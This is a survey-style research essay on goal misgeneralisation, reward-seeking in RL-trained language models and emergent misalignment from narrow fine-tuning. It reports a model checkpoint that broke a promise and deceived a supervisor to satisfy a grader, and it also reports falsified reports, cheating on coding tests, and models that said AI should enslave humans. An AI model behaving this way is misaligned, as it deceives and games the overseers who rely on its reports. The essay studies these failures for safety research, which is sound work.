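To say that an agent has the wrong goal, we need a testable definition of a goal. Here, an outcome is a system's goal if assuming that the system pursues it predicts the system's behaviour across varied situations better than extrapolating from similar past situations does. The system need not want the outcome or represent it internally.

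Suppose a delivery robot has always used the same corridor to reach its charger, and we block the corridor. If the robot finds another route, we can predict its behaviour from the outcome "reach the charger". If it keeps driving into the barrier, it has only a habit, an action tied to a familiar cue. A stated aim is different from both, because a robot that talks could name the charger as its aim and still drive into the barrier. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly described a method of addition that it had not used.

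The definition is useful only if we choose the candidate goals and the similarity measure before the test. Any behaviour maximises some reward, such as a reward for exactly that behaviour, and we could fit a flexible enough similarity measure to any behaviour after seeing it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a comparison of this kind. They ask how probable an agent's path τ is under two mixtures:

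$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\, \eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\, \eta(d)$$

The first mixture covers agents that pursue some reward R, and the second covers "devices", policies that follow fixed rules d without optimising anything. The η terms are prior weights. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment but its path is more probable under the first mixture than under the second.

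Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a small grid. A path that led reliably to the target's former location was about eight million times more probable under the goal-directed mixture than under the device mixture. A memorised route that failed from a new starting point was more probable under the device mixture. However, they generated these paths to be clear cases, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Their devices are not smoothers, so the test separates goals from unoptimised behaviour in general rather than from similarity-based behaviour in particular.

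### From internal search to an unintended goal

The argument that training may produce unintended goals comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues. The paper starts by distinguishing a system that has been optimised for something from one that itself optimises for something. Training optimises an image classifier for accuracy, but the classifier itself generally doesn't search for anything.

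The argument starts from the premise that training can produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that runs a search or optimisation of its own. The linear attention layers that perform gradient descent in a forward pass show that this can happen, but not that it usually does. Training rewards good outputs however the network produces them, and a collection of heuristics like the one in Llama3-8B may be easier to find than a search. A fixed number of layers also limits how long a search can run, unless the model can write out its intermediate steps.

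Almost by definition, a search has an objective, because it needs a criterion for choosing between results. But that objective may have nothing to do with the world outside the computation. If a network that solves least squares in context could choose between an easy prompt and a hard one, nothing in its computation would favour the easy one. An objective becomes a goal in the operational sense only if it ranks the outcomes of actions and the network selects actions by that ranking.

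The next step in the argument is that the learned objective need only agree with the intended one on the training data. Two objectives that favour the same actions throughout training earn the same reward, but they may not be equally likely to emerge. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitutes that are simpler than the intended objective or that provide more frequent feedback. By the same reasoning, training should favour the intended objective when it is the simpler one.

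Outside the training distribution, the system may competently pursue an objective other than the one it was trained on. This requires it to stay competent in situations where the two objectives diverge. The regression transformers often lost accuracy as soon as the answers grew larger, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming such competence. If the system's search breaks down in the same situations in which its objective goes wrong, it will act confusedly rather than competently pursue the wrong outcome.

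We would also expect a smoother over training situations to show confusion. Suppose such an agent learned to go left at a red sign and right at a blue one, and now sees both. If the two memories stay equally similar to its situation, it is equally likely to go left or right at each step, so the chance that it takes ten steps in the same direction is 1 in 512. An agent pursuing an outcome on one side would keep going toward that side.

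When training can change which situations an agent treats as similar, smoothing becomes much harder to distinguish from pursuing a goal. For example, if the learned features include the direction from the agent to a coin, an agent that averages its responses to similar situations will go towards the coin in every level, just as it would if the coin were its goal.

### Competent agents in the wrong place

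In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They found similar failures in other games.

| Game | During training | Change at test time | Result |
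|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Agent runs to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Agent goes to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | Yellow gem and red line | Agent chooses the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, reward for chests only | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collects all the keys before the last chest |

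A similarity account with learned features would have predicted much of this. In the CoinRun test, the terrain and enemies were familiar, and only the coin had moved. If training had given the coin's position little weight, the test levels were hardly new to the agent, so its competence should have carried over. The choice of the gem suggests that similarity in colour counted for more than similarity in shape. Under either account, predicting that preference would have required examining the agent first.

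A follow-up test casts doubt on whether the CoinRun agent had a goal at all. When the experimenters made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. "Keep moving right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "reach the end", and moving right while dodging obstacles could be a habit rather than a goal. The agent's critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to states just before the wall, so the agent did not simply act on one objective shared by all its parts. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

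When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often at test time. In the other 98%, going to the coin and going right earn the same reward, so only the 2% train the agent to tell them apart. Training can do this by making the coin's position matter more. If the agent had instead weighted all its training levels equally, under a fixed measure of similarity, the 98% would have outweighed the 2%. The large effect therefore counts against a fixed measure of similarity, but it fits both a learned measure and a learned goal.

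In the maze, variation helped less. The experimenters placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. When the cheese is near the corner, going to the corner is a good approximation of going to the cheese, so these levels gave the agent little incentive to change. The effect of variation seems to depend on both the number of varied levels and how strongly they separate the candidate goals.

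Agents may not always need more reward information to generalise correctly. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any reward information from them and generalised correctly where a standard agent did not. Seeing the coin away from the wall shows that the coin and the wall are separate features, but not which one the designers care about.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds to the definition the requirement that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. This excludes agents that fail only because the task has become too hard for them.

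Shah and colleagues trained one agent to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, alongside an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that followed a wrong order, the agent kept following the bot, navigating skilfully while its reward became more and more negative. When they instead flipped everything the agent saw upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. We would expect the agent to stay competent with a new partner but fail with flipped input if its competence depends on how familiar the input looks, though a planner with a fragile visual system would behave the same way.

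A second agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It still collected apples, but fewer than an agent trained on long episodes. Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are around. An intermediate goal is hard to distinguish from a blend of familiar responses, so this result fits the smoothing account. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, removed the problem.

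The same failure can occur at the prompt level. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model evaluates an expression with exactly two unknown variables by asking the user for each value. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering. Given three unknowns, it correctly asked three questions. Copying the examples would explain the needless question but not the three correct ones, since every example had only two unknowns. Gopher appears to have picked up a procedure that works for more variables than it had seen, together with an unwanted rule that it must ask at least one question.

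### Looking ahead in chess

None of these experiments shows a search inside the agent. The best evidence for one comes from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Its policy network is a transformer that treats each board square as a token. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied how this network chooses a move in a single forward pass.

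"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports three kinds of evidence that the policy network of the chess engine Leela looks ahead. Altering the network's activations on certain squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of current move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could also read out the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where Leela found a single best line.

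Learned similarity might explain the probe's success, because tactical patterns recur in chess and a network could store each pattern with its usual continuation. It less naturally explains the heads that move information between future and present squares, especially since intervening on those future squares changes the choice of move. The evidence therefore favours a learned procedure, at least in the positions tested, which Jenner and colleagues selected because simple heuristics were unlikely to solve them.

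Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finds that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or is overridden, and concludes that learned priors override it. If so, a network can contain a working search and still play the move its priors favour, so finding the search is not enough to predict what the network will do.

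The argument from learned optimisation also requires more than look-ahead. A planner compares the positions it foresees by some standard of what is good, and none of the three kinds of evidence isolates such a standard inside Leela. A stronger experiment would find this standard, alter it and check whether the network starts to plan towards a different result.

### Acting on what the grader rewards

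Language models trained by RL are a harder case, because a model may pursue the reward itself. An automated grader scores the model's outputs. If the grader always rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to get a high score behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers intend.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from habit by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which those beliefs cause the model's behaviour, which fits the operational definition of a goal well. If a model writes code in a certain style out of habit, changing its beliefs about the grader should not change that style.

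They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code and another authority, such as users, that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on any of this, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is

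$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Putting the grader in conflict with another authority is essential, because a model that reads only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It consistently identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models. For the user-pleasing model, it worked on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model slightly favored the grader over users. They attribute this to the model's incomplete training, which is plausible but makes the validation less conclusive.

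They then applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Which side the model took changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and European Union law. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents of any kind. The rise was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some others.

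The test also worked for honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it received any documents, so the documents about honesty caused most of the difference. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, produced a similar contrast.

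Models trained to cheat on programming tests also became more sensitive to the grader. On one style of code, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the cheating methods these models had learned, which suggests that they learned something broader than those methods.

A smoother over surface features would not have predicted these results, since a memo about graders looks nothing like a Python program. A smoother over learned features might have, because RL on graded tasks could link a model's representation of coding problems to its representation of graders. Documents about graders would then affect its code more than documents about European law. If so, the effect should be strongest on tasks that resemble RL training, and Højmark and colleagues do say that reward-seeking can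 vary with context. The written reasoning is harder to explain this way, because in it a late checkpoint reasoned from a desired outcome to an action. It recalled both authorities' wishes, worked out that the grader would fail an honest answer and chose to deceive the supervisor. However, the published transcripts are hand-picked and do not show how often this happens.

The rise over training comes from a single RL run, and most of the tasks are short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, but did not find it. This is a reason to doubt that every RL run produces reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence that Olmo 3 has none, because the method needed much adjustment before it worked, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that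 the model did not absorb the documents.

### Which traits spread during training

Whether an RL run produces a goal, a habit or neither depends on what spreads while it lasts. Researchers have begun to describe this with equations from population genetics, treating a model's possible outputs as a population and reward as selection. In its simplest form, the Price equation gives the change in a trait's average level T as

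$$\Delta T = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

where s measures the trait in an output, w is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of a model's outputs have a trait, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 relative to the others. The covariance is 0.05 and w̄ is 1.1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to about 54.5%.

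A trait can spread even when the reward does not directly depend on it. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that correlated with quality also spread. The Price equation tracked its rise closely. That agreement does little to explain why a trait spreads, because the equation is a form of bookkeeping that holds for habits and goals alike. It also covers only the training prompts, not new situations. To help identify the causes, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

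How fast reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens a behaviour depends on both its reward and how often the model already produces it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of a model's attempts, with average advantage Ā over the group, gains log-weight in proportion to π · Ā in each batch. If the behaviour scores g standard deviations above the alternatives, its advantage over the group average is (1 − π)g, so its growth is proportional to π(1 − π)g. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts therefore grows about 25 times more slowly than an equally rewarded one at 50%, and a behaviour that never appears cannot grow at all. The report found that starting frequencies and rewards together predicted the course of RL better than starting frequencies alone.

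Growth can also be abrupt. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied small agents that had to overcome a habit of persisting and learn to switch strategy after their own failures. With too few successes, they kept persisting. Above a threshold number of successes, they learned to switch across different rules, because success on any rule strengthened a shared mechanism. This looks like learning a general procedure, but the training-level kernel also predicts it when different rules depend on the same weights.

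This kind of sharing could also help reward-seeking spread, because working out what earns reward is useful in many environments. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simple calculation shows how training on more environments can favor a general strategy over tricks that each work in only one. Suppose a run has 100 updates, divided equally among its environments. Each update adds 0.5 to the log-weight of that environment's trick and 0.1 to that of the general strategy. The tricks start at 0 and the general strategy at -5, which makes it about 150 times less likely than each trick. The general strategy ends at 5 however many environments there are. With 5 environments, each trick ends at 10 and remains more likely than the general strategy in its own environment. With 20, each trick ends at only 2.5, so the general strategy is more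 likely in every environment. *Physics of RL* finds the same trade-off in a more detailed toy model, where enough diversity makes reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very unlikely. Task diversity had a comparable effect in regression, where having more tasks made memorizing them less worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that a trick learned in one environment is useless in the others. If the 20 environments were nearly identical, one trick would work in all of them and gain 50. The result therefore depends on how similar the environments are for the model. Puria (2026), summarising the framework of *Physics of RL* in *Puria's Shortform*, states that both the tendency to act on a motivation and the skill in acting on it carry over between domains according to their similarity. The theory thus explains the spread of a goal by similarity, but once the goal has spread, pursuit of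 the outcome may still be the better predictor of what the model does.

Varied training environments also favour skills such as careful reasoning and arithmetic, which help in many environments but are not goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a family of related goals plausible. These goals could lead to different behaviour after training, so a theory that predicts only the spread of general strategies does not predict which goal an agent will learn.

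Traits that developers want can also generalize beyond the training tasks. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of RL on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's ordinary training. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks outside the training set than a model given the same amount of RL without this data. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking in other domains.

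Learned similarity predicts this if honest answers about health and code share internal features. A general goal of being honest also predicts it, and so does reward-seeking, since a model that has become better at recognising what graders look for would also score well on graded benchmarks. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the trained model was harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that the change was more than superficial. To rule out reward-seeking, one could make the model believe that graders no longer reward honesty and see whether it stays honest.

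## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour on unrelated inputs

Training on a narrow set of examples can spread bad behaviour as well as good to unrelated inputs. Suppose we fine-tune a language model only on harmful answers to medical questions, then ask it about money. If the model compares inputs by their wording, the effect of training should fade as questions move away from medicine, and its answers about money should hardly change. If it compares inputs by learned features, the effect should appear wherever the features that training strengthened are active. If training has given the model a general trait such as malice, the effect should appear wherever malice could influence an answer.

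The last two predictions are hard to separate, because a trait can itself be a learned feature. They differ mainly in how the effect of fine-tuning should vary with distance from the fine-tuning data. If the effect depends on learned similarity, which comes in degrees, answers to some questions should change more than others, and measurements of the model before fine-tuning should indicate which. If fine-tuning instead changes a trait that applies everywhere, there is no reason to expect the effect to shrink with distance.

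### Insecure code with and without an innocent purpose

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the best-known case in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw and no comment. The requests never mentioned security. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time when asked eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

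The rate of misaligned answers depends on the model and the questions. It was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6% for GPT-4o on a longer list of 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Neither produced similar misalignment. Because the teaching version contains the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the misalignment. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply but weren't broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models mostly still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the training data implies.

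We can make this idea more precise by treating the model as an average over the kinds of author in its pretraining data, weighted by how well each fits the new data. Suppose malicious authors start with a weight of 1%, and each unexplained flaw is three times as likely to come from a malicious author as from an ordinary one. After five flaws, the odds have grown by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, and the malicious weight is 71%. If the user had asked for the flaws, both kinds of author would be equally likely to supply them, and the weight would stay at 1%. This is the same kind of average as in the regression experiments, with kinds of author in place of the weight vectors of remembered tasks. An account based on intent can therefore also be a form of smoothing, over kinds of author instead of examples.

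The teaching control did not reduce misalignment in every model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets and found misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of samples after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version. These rates are low, but the difference is the opposite of what the intent account predicts.

The main effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. In their experiments, it appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the coding task, so stopping early could often prevent it. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would be enough. When they trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on secure and insecure code, the two groups began to diverge after about 40 steps,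 while performance on the coding task was still improving.

### Wording, format and hidden signals

Similarity to the training format still affects how often fine-tuned models give misaligned answers. When Betley and colleagues asked the insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template, misaligned answers became more common, even in models that had seemed unaffected. They found the same pattern in models fine-tuned on number sequences that a model had written under instructions to be evil. Misalignment was strongest when the test question was worded like the training prompts.

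In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the training data but kept its content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Training on the new format reduced misalignment in each case, by 52.5% on average. The similarity account easily explains the drop for advice rewritten as code, since the test questions were ordinary chat. It doesn't explain why insecure code also produced less misalignment when rewritten as advice, which is closer to chat.

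Other evidence shows more clearly that a measure of similarity based only on wording is inadequate. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences from a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even after the experimenters remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The remaining sequences don't resemble malicious answers. The effect requires both models to start from the same weights, according to a summary in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). That requirement makes sense if similarity depends on which weights two outputs share, as in the tangent kernel, because training on two texts that look unrelated to a reader can still change the same weights.

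### Persona features and shared directions

If one learned feature connects insecure code with malicious answers, researchers should be able to find and change it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for it in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into a few active features at a time. They trained it on pretraining text, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice.

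"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" selects, from 2.1 million features, the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the direction of the strongest, called the "toxic persona", to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations suppressed them. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects behaviour in both directions.

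Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, not only insecure code, made models misaligned. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment. The grader supplied only a score, so the model could not have copied its misalignment from text written by a malicious author. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment, which suggests that the original training had mostly changed how active existing features were.

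Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the model learned the character in pretraining.

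Other features become weaker. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that restoring some of them realigns misaligned models, though many of the same features cause only limited misalignment when suppressed in the original model. These findings are consistent with the rival explanation in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training. Erosion can't be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model with no safety training, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse.

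Other studies look for a single direction of misalignment common to different training sets. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Li and colleagues, extracted such directions from models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice and found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues found similar values between advice datasets, but not between advice and code. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, and −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code.

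In the model trained on medical advice, removing the medical-advice direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. Misalignment therefore does not always depend on the same direction. This is consistent with the shared features that Wang and colleagues found, because a model can have several misaligned characters and different data can strengthen different ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) accordingly measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, and warns that the overall rate can change substantially depending on which judge scores the answers.

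Even a very small change to the weights can cause the effect. Betley and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which it appears after a rank-one update, which changes a weight matrix W by the product of two vectors:

$$(W + u v^\top)\,x = Wx + (v \cdot x)\,u$$

The vector u determines what the change does, and the dot product v · x determines how strongly it applies to the input x. If u points towards a malicious character, the model behaves as though it has acquired a trait, but the trait is stronger for inputs that more closely match the learned pattern v. In this simple case, the trait account describes u and the similarity account describes v.

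### Why the broad change is easier to learn

The model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other behaviour, but training may not find that solution. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each medical question activates a general feature for "someone wants advice" with strength 3 and a feature for "medicine" with strength 1. Harmful answers require weights a and b such that 3a + b = 1. Many weights satisfy this, and a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 have the smallest sum of squares. With these weights, a financial question, which activates only the general feature, gets a score of 0.9. The narrow solution, a = 0 and b = 1, fits the training data equally well, but its sum of squares is ten times as large.

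Soligo and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* that language models learn the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise the evidence as showing that the broad solution does better on measures of efficiency and stability. They also tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. No schedule gave a meaningfully better-behaved model at the same or lower training loss, but they tested only one model and one dataset.

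Restricting which features can change is more effective. Nadaf found a small set of directions in Qwen, before fine-tuning, that separate reckless from cautious speakers. Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked what the training data taught. *BLOCK-EM* instead penalises training that strengthens a fixed set of features, and reports up to 95% less emergent misalignment across six subject areas with no loss of performance on the training task. A model can therefore learn the narrow task without most of the broad change, even though ordinary training usually produces both.

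### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century voice

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour broadly without making it behave badly. Clarke and colleagues describe the "weird generalization" experiments of December 2025, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The training data contained only 208 such names. The model then answered unrelated questions like someone from the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in open models.

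After fine-tuning, the model assumed a nineteenth-century setting in answers unrelated to birds, even though a rule such as "use old names for birds" would have fit this training data perfectly and left other answers unchanged. Two explanations, both proposed after the result, can account for this. One is learned similarity, because old bird names and other nineteenth-century writing occur together in pretraining text. The other is averaging over possible authors, because a writer from 1838 is more likely than a modern one to use these names.

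Clarke and colleagues ran a sharper test on two open models. In their fine-tuning data, old bird names always followed one user name. The researchers then added examples in which other users received current bird names. With only the old names, at most 10% of answers to the original user sounded nineteenth-century. Adding the current names raised that rate to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma-3-4b-it, but the rate for other users stayed low.

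A smoother with a fixed measure of similarity cannot do this, because it counts every added example as an ordinary modern answer, and adding such answers to a weighted average can only lower the nineteenth-century share. Dilution usually does weaken the effect of fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues report that, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

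A kernel machine can do what the smoother cannot, because its weights may be negative. Clarke and colleagues explain their result with ridge regression, which the small example above can illustrate if the general feature now stands for "name a bird" and the weaker one for the user's name. With old names only, the smallest solution gives the user's name a weight of 0.1, so that name has little effect on other topics. The added examples require a score of zero when only the bird feature is active. This forces a = 0 and b = 1, so the user's name alone now produces the full effect. The model has learned which feature distinguishes the two groups, although the features are fixed.

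### The same kind of effect from examples in the prompt

Narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broadly misaligned models, according to the title of an October 2025 paper by Afonin and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite. Prompting changes no weights, so the broad effect must then come from what the model had already learned, rather than from changes to weights that many answers share. This fits the view that a model averages over possible authors, because examples are evidence about their author whether they appear in a prompt or in training.

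Li and colleagues tried to compare prompting and fine-tuning directly. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code, and prompted the original models with either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. For each method, they tested whether answers became less evil as questions got farther from the insecure code, measuring distance with the original model's internal activations.

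| Method | Average evilness, 0 to 100 | Rank correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.745 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.082 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.429 |

The paper concludes that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from taking on a general evil persona. The fine-tuning result supports this, since the effect faded with distance from the insecure code in all four models. But the comparison with prompt examples is less fair than it looks, because those eight examples answered general questions, not coding requests. The output of a smoother over the prompt would depend on distance from these examples, not from the insecure code. Ordinary chat questions are probably far from the code and close to the examples, which would produce the positive correlation in the table. A fair test would put the same insecure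 code in the prompt and in the fine-tuning data, then measure distance from that code in both cases.

### Forecasts made from the original model

No account predicted emergent misalignment before it was found. Betley and colleagues write that the result surprised even researchers in the field. The accounts can still be judged by their later predictions.

Li and colleagues' measure of a question's distance from the training data predicts which questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, including bad medical and financial advice, closer questions tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. In the original models the correlation was only −0.07, so the closer questions were not simply the ones that already drew evil answers. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li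 and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions and chose the best-performing layer after seeing the results, though many other layers also worked. For the advice datasets, closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which could explain part of the correlation.

Smaller changes to a question, such as a paraphrase or random text added to its end, could shift evilness a lot, but Li and colleagues found that distance hardly predicted these shifts. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' answers on other questions predicted the shifts better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. Fitting that direction requires results from a fine-tuned model first, so its predictions are a weaker kind of forecast.

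Nadaf's forecast comes closer to the training-level kernel. He computed how the first step of fine-tuning would shift the model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one on each question. The predicted shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts over as many as 375 steps. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds a theory on the related assumption that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. However, Nadaf's forecast mostly identified questions on which any training would easily shift the model's answers. It also predicted shifts for the teaching version of the code, and a step on harmless conversation pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than a step on insecure code did.

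Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared surface and learned similarity directly in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four base models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and measured how far each model moved towards 66 values. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with these effects, while similarity between the models' internal activity when acting on the values reached 0.45. Applying the same text comparison to example answers also raised the correlation substantially, so part of the improvement comes from comparing conduct rather than descriptions. A correlation of 0.45 still leaves most of the variation unexplained, although the measurements were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.89.

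How widely a fine-tuned habit spreads depends on the training context as well as the subject. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, taught two models habits such as mentioning goblins or flattering users, each under one of 15 system prompts. They then compared how often the habit appeared under that prompt and under others. Habits tended to spread more widely when the training prompt produced internal activity closer to that of the model's default assistant. Distance from the default correlated with how confined the habit was to its training prompt, at 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

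Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance before teaching the habit, by training a "playful" context to reproduce the default assistant's answers. The gap in cheating on programming tests between the training context and other contexts then fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. The gap in flattery fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points, but a control that barely changed the distance also reduced it, to 16.9. Distance therefore seems to affect how far a habit spreads, though some of the change came from the extra training.

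For developers, the most usable forecast may be one that ignores internal activity. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models under many settings and compared the rate of unsafe answers inside the training subject, p_in, with the rate in another subject, p_out. The two followed approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

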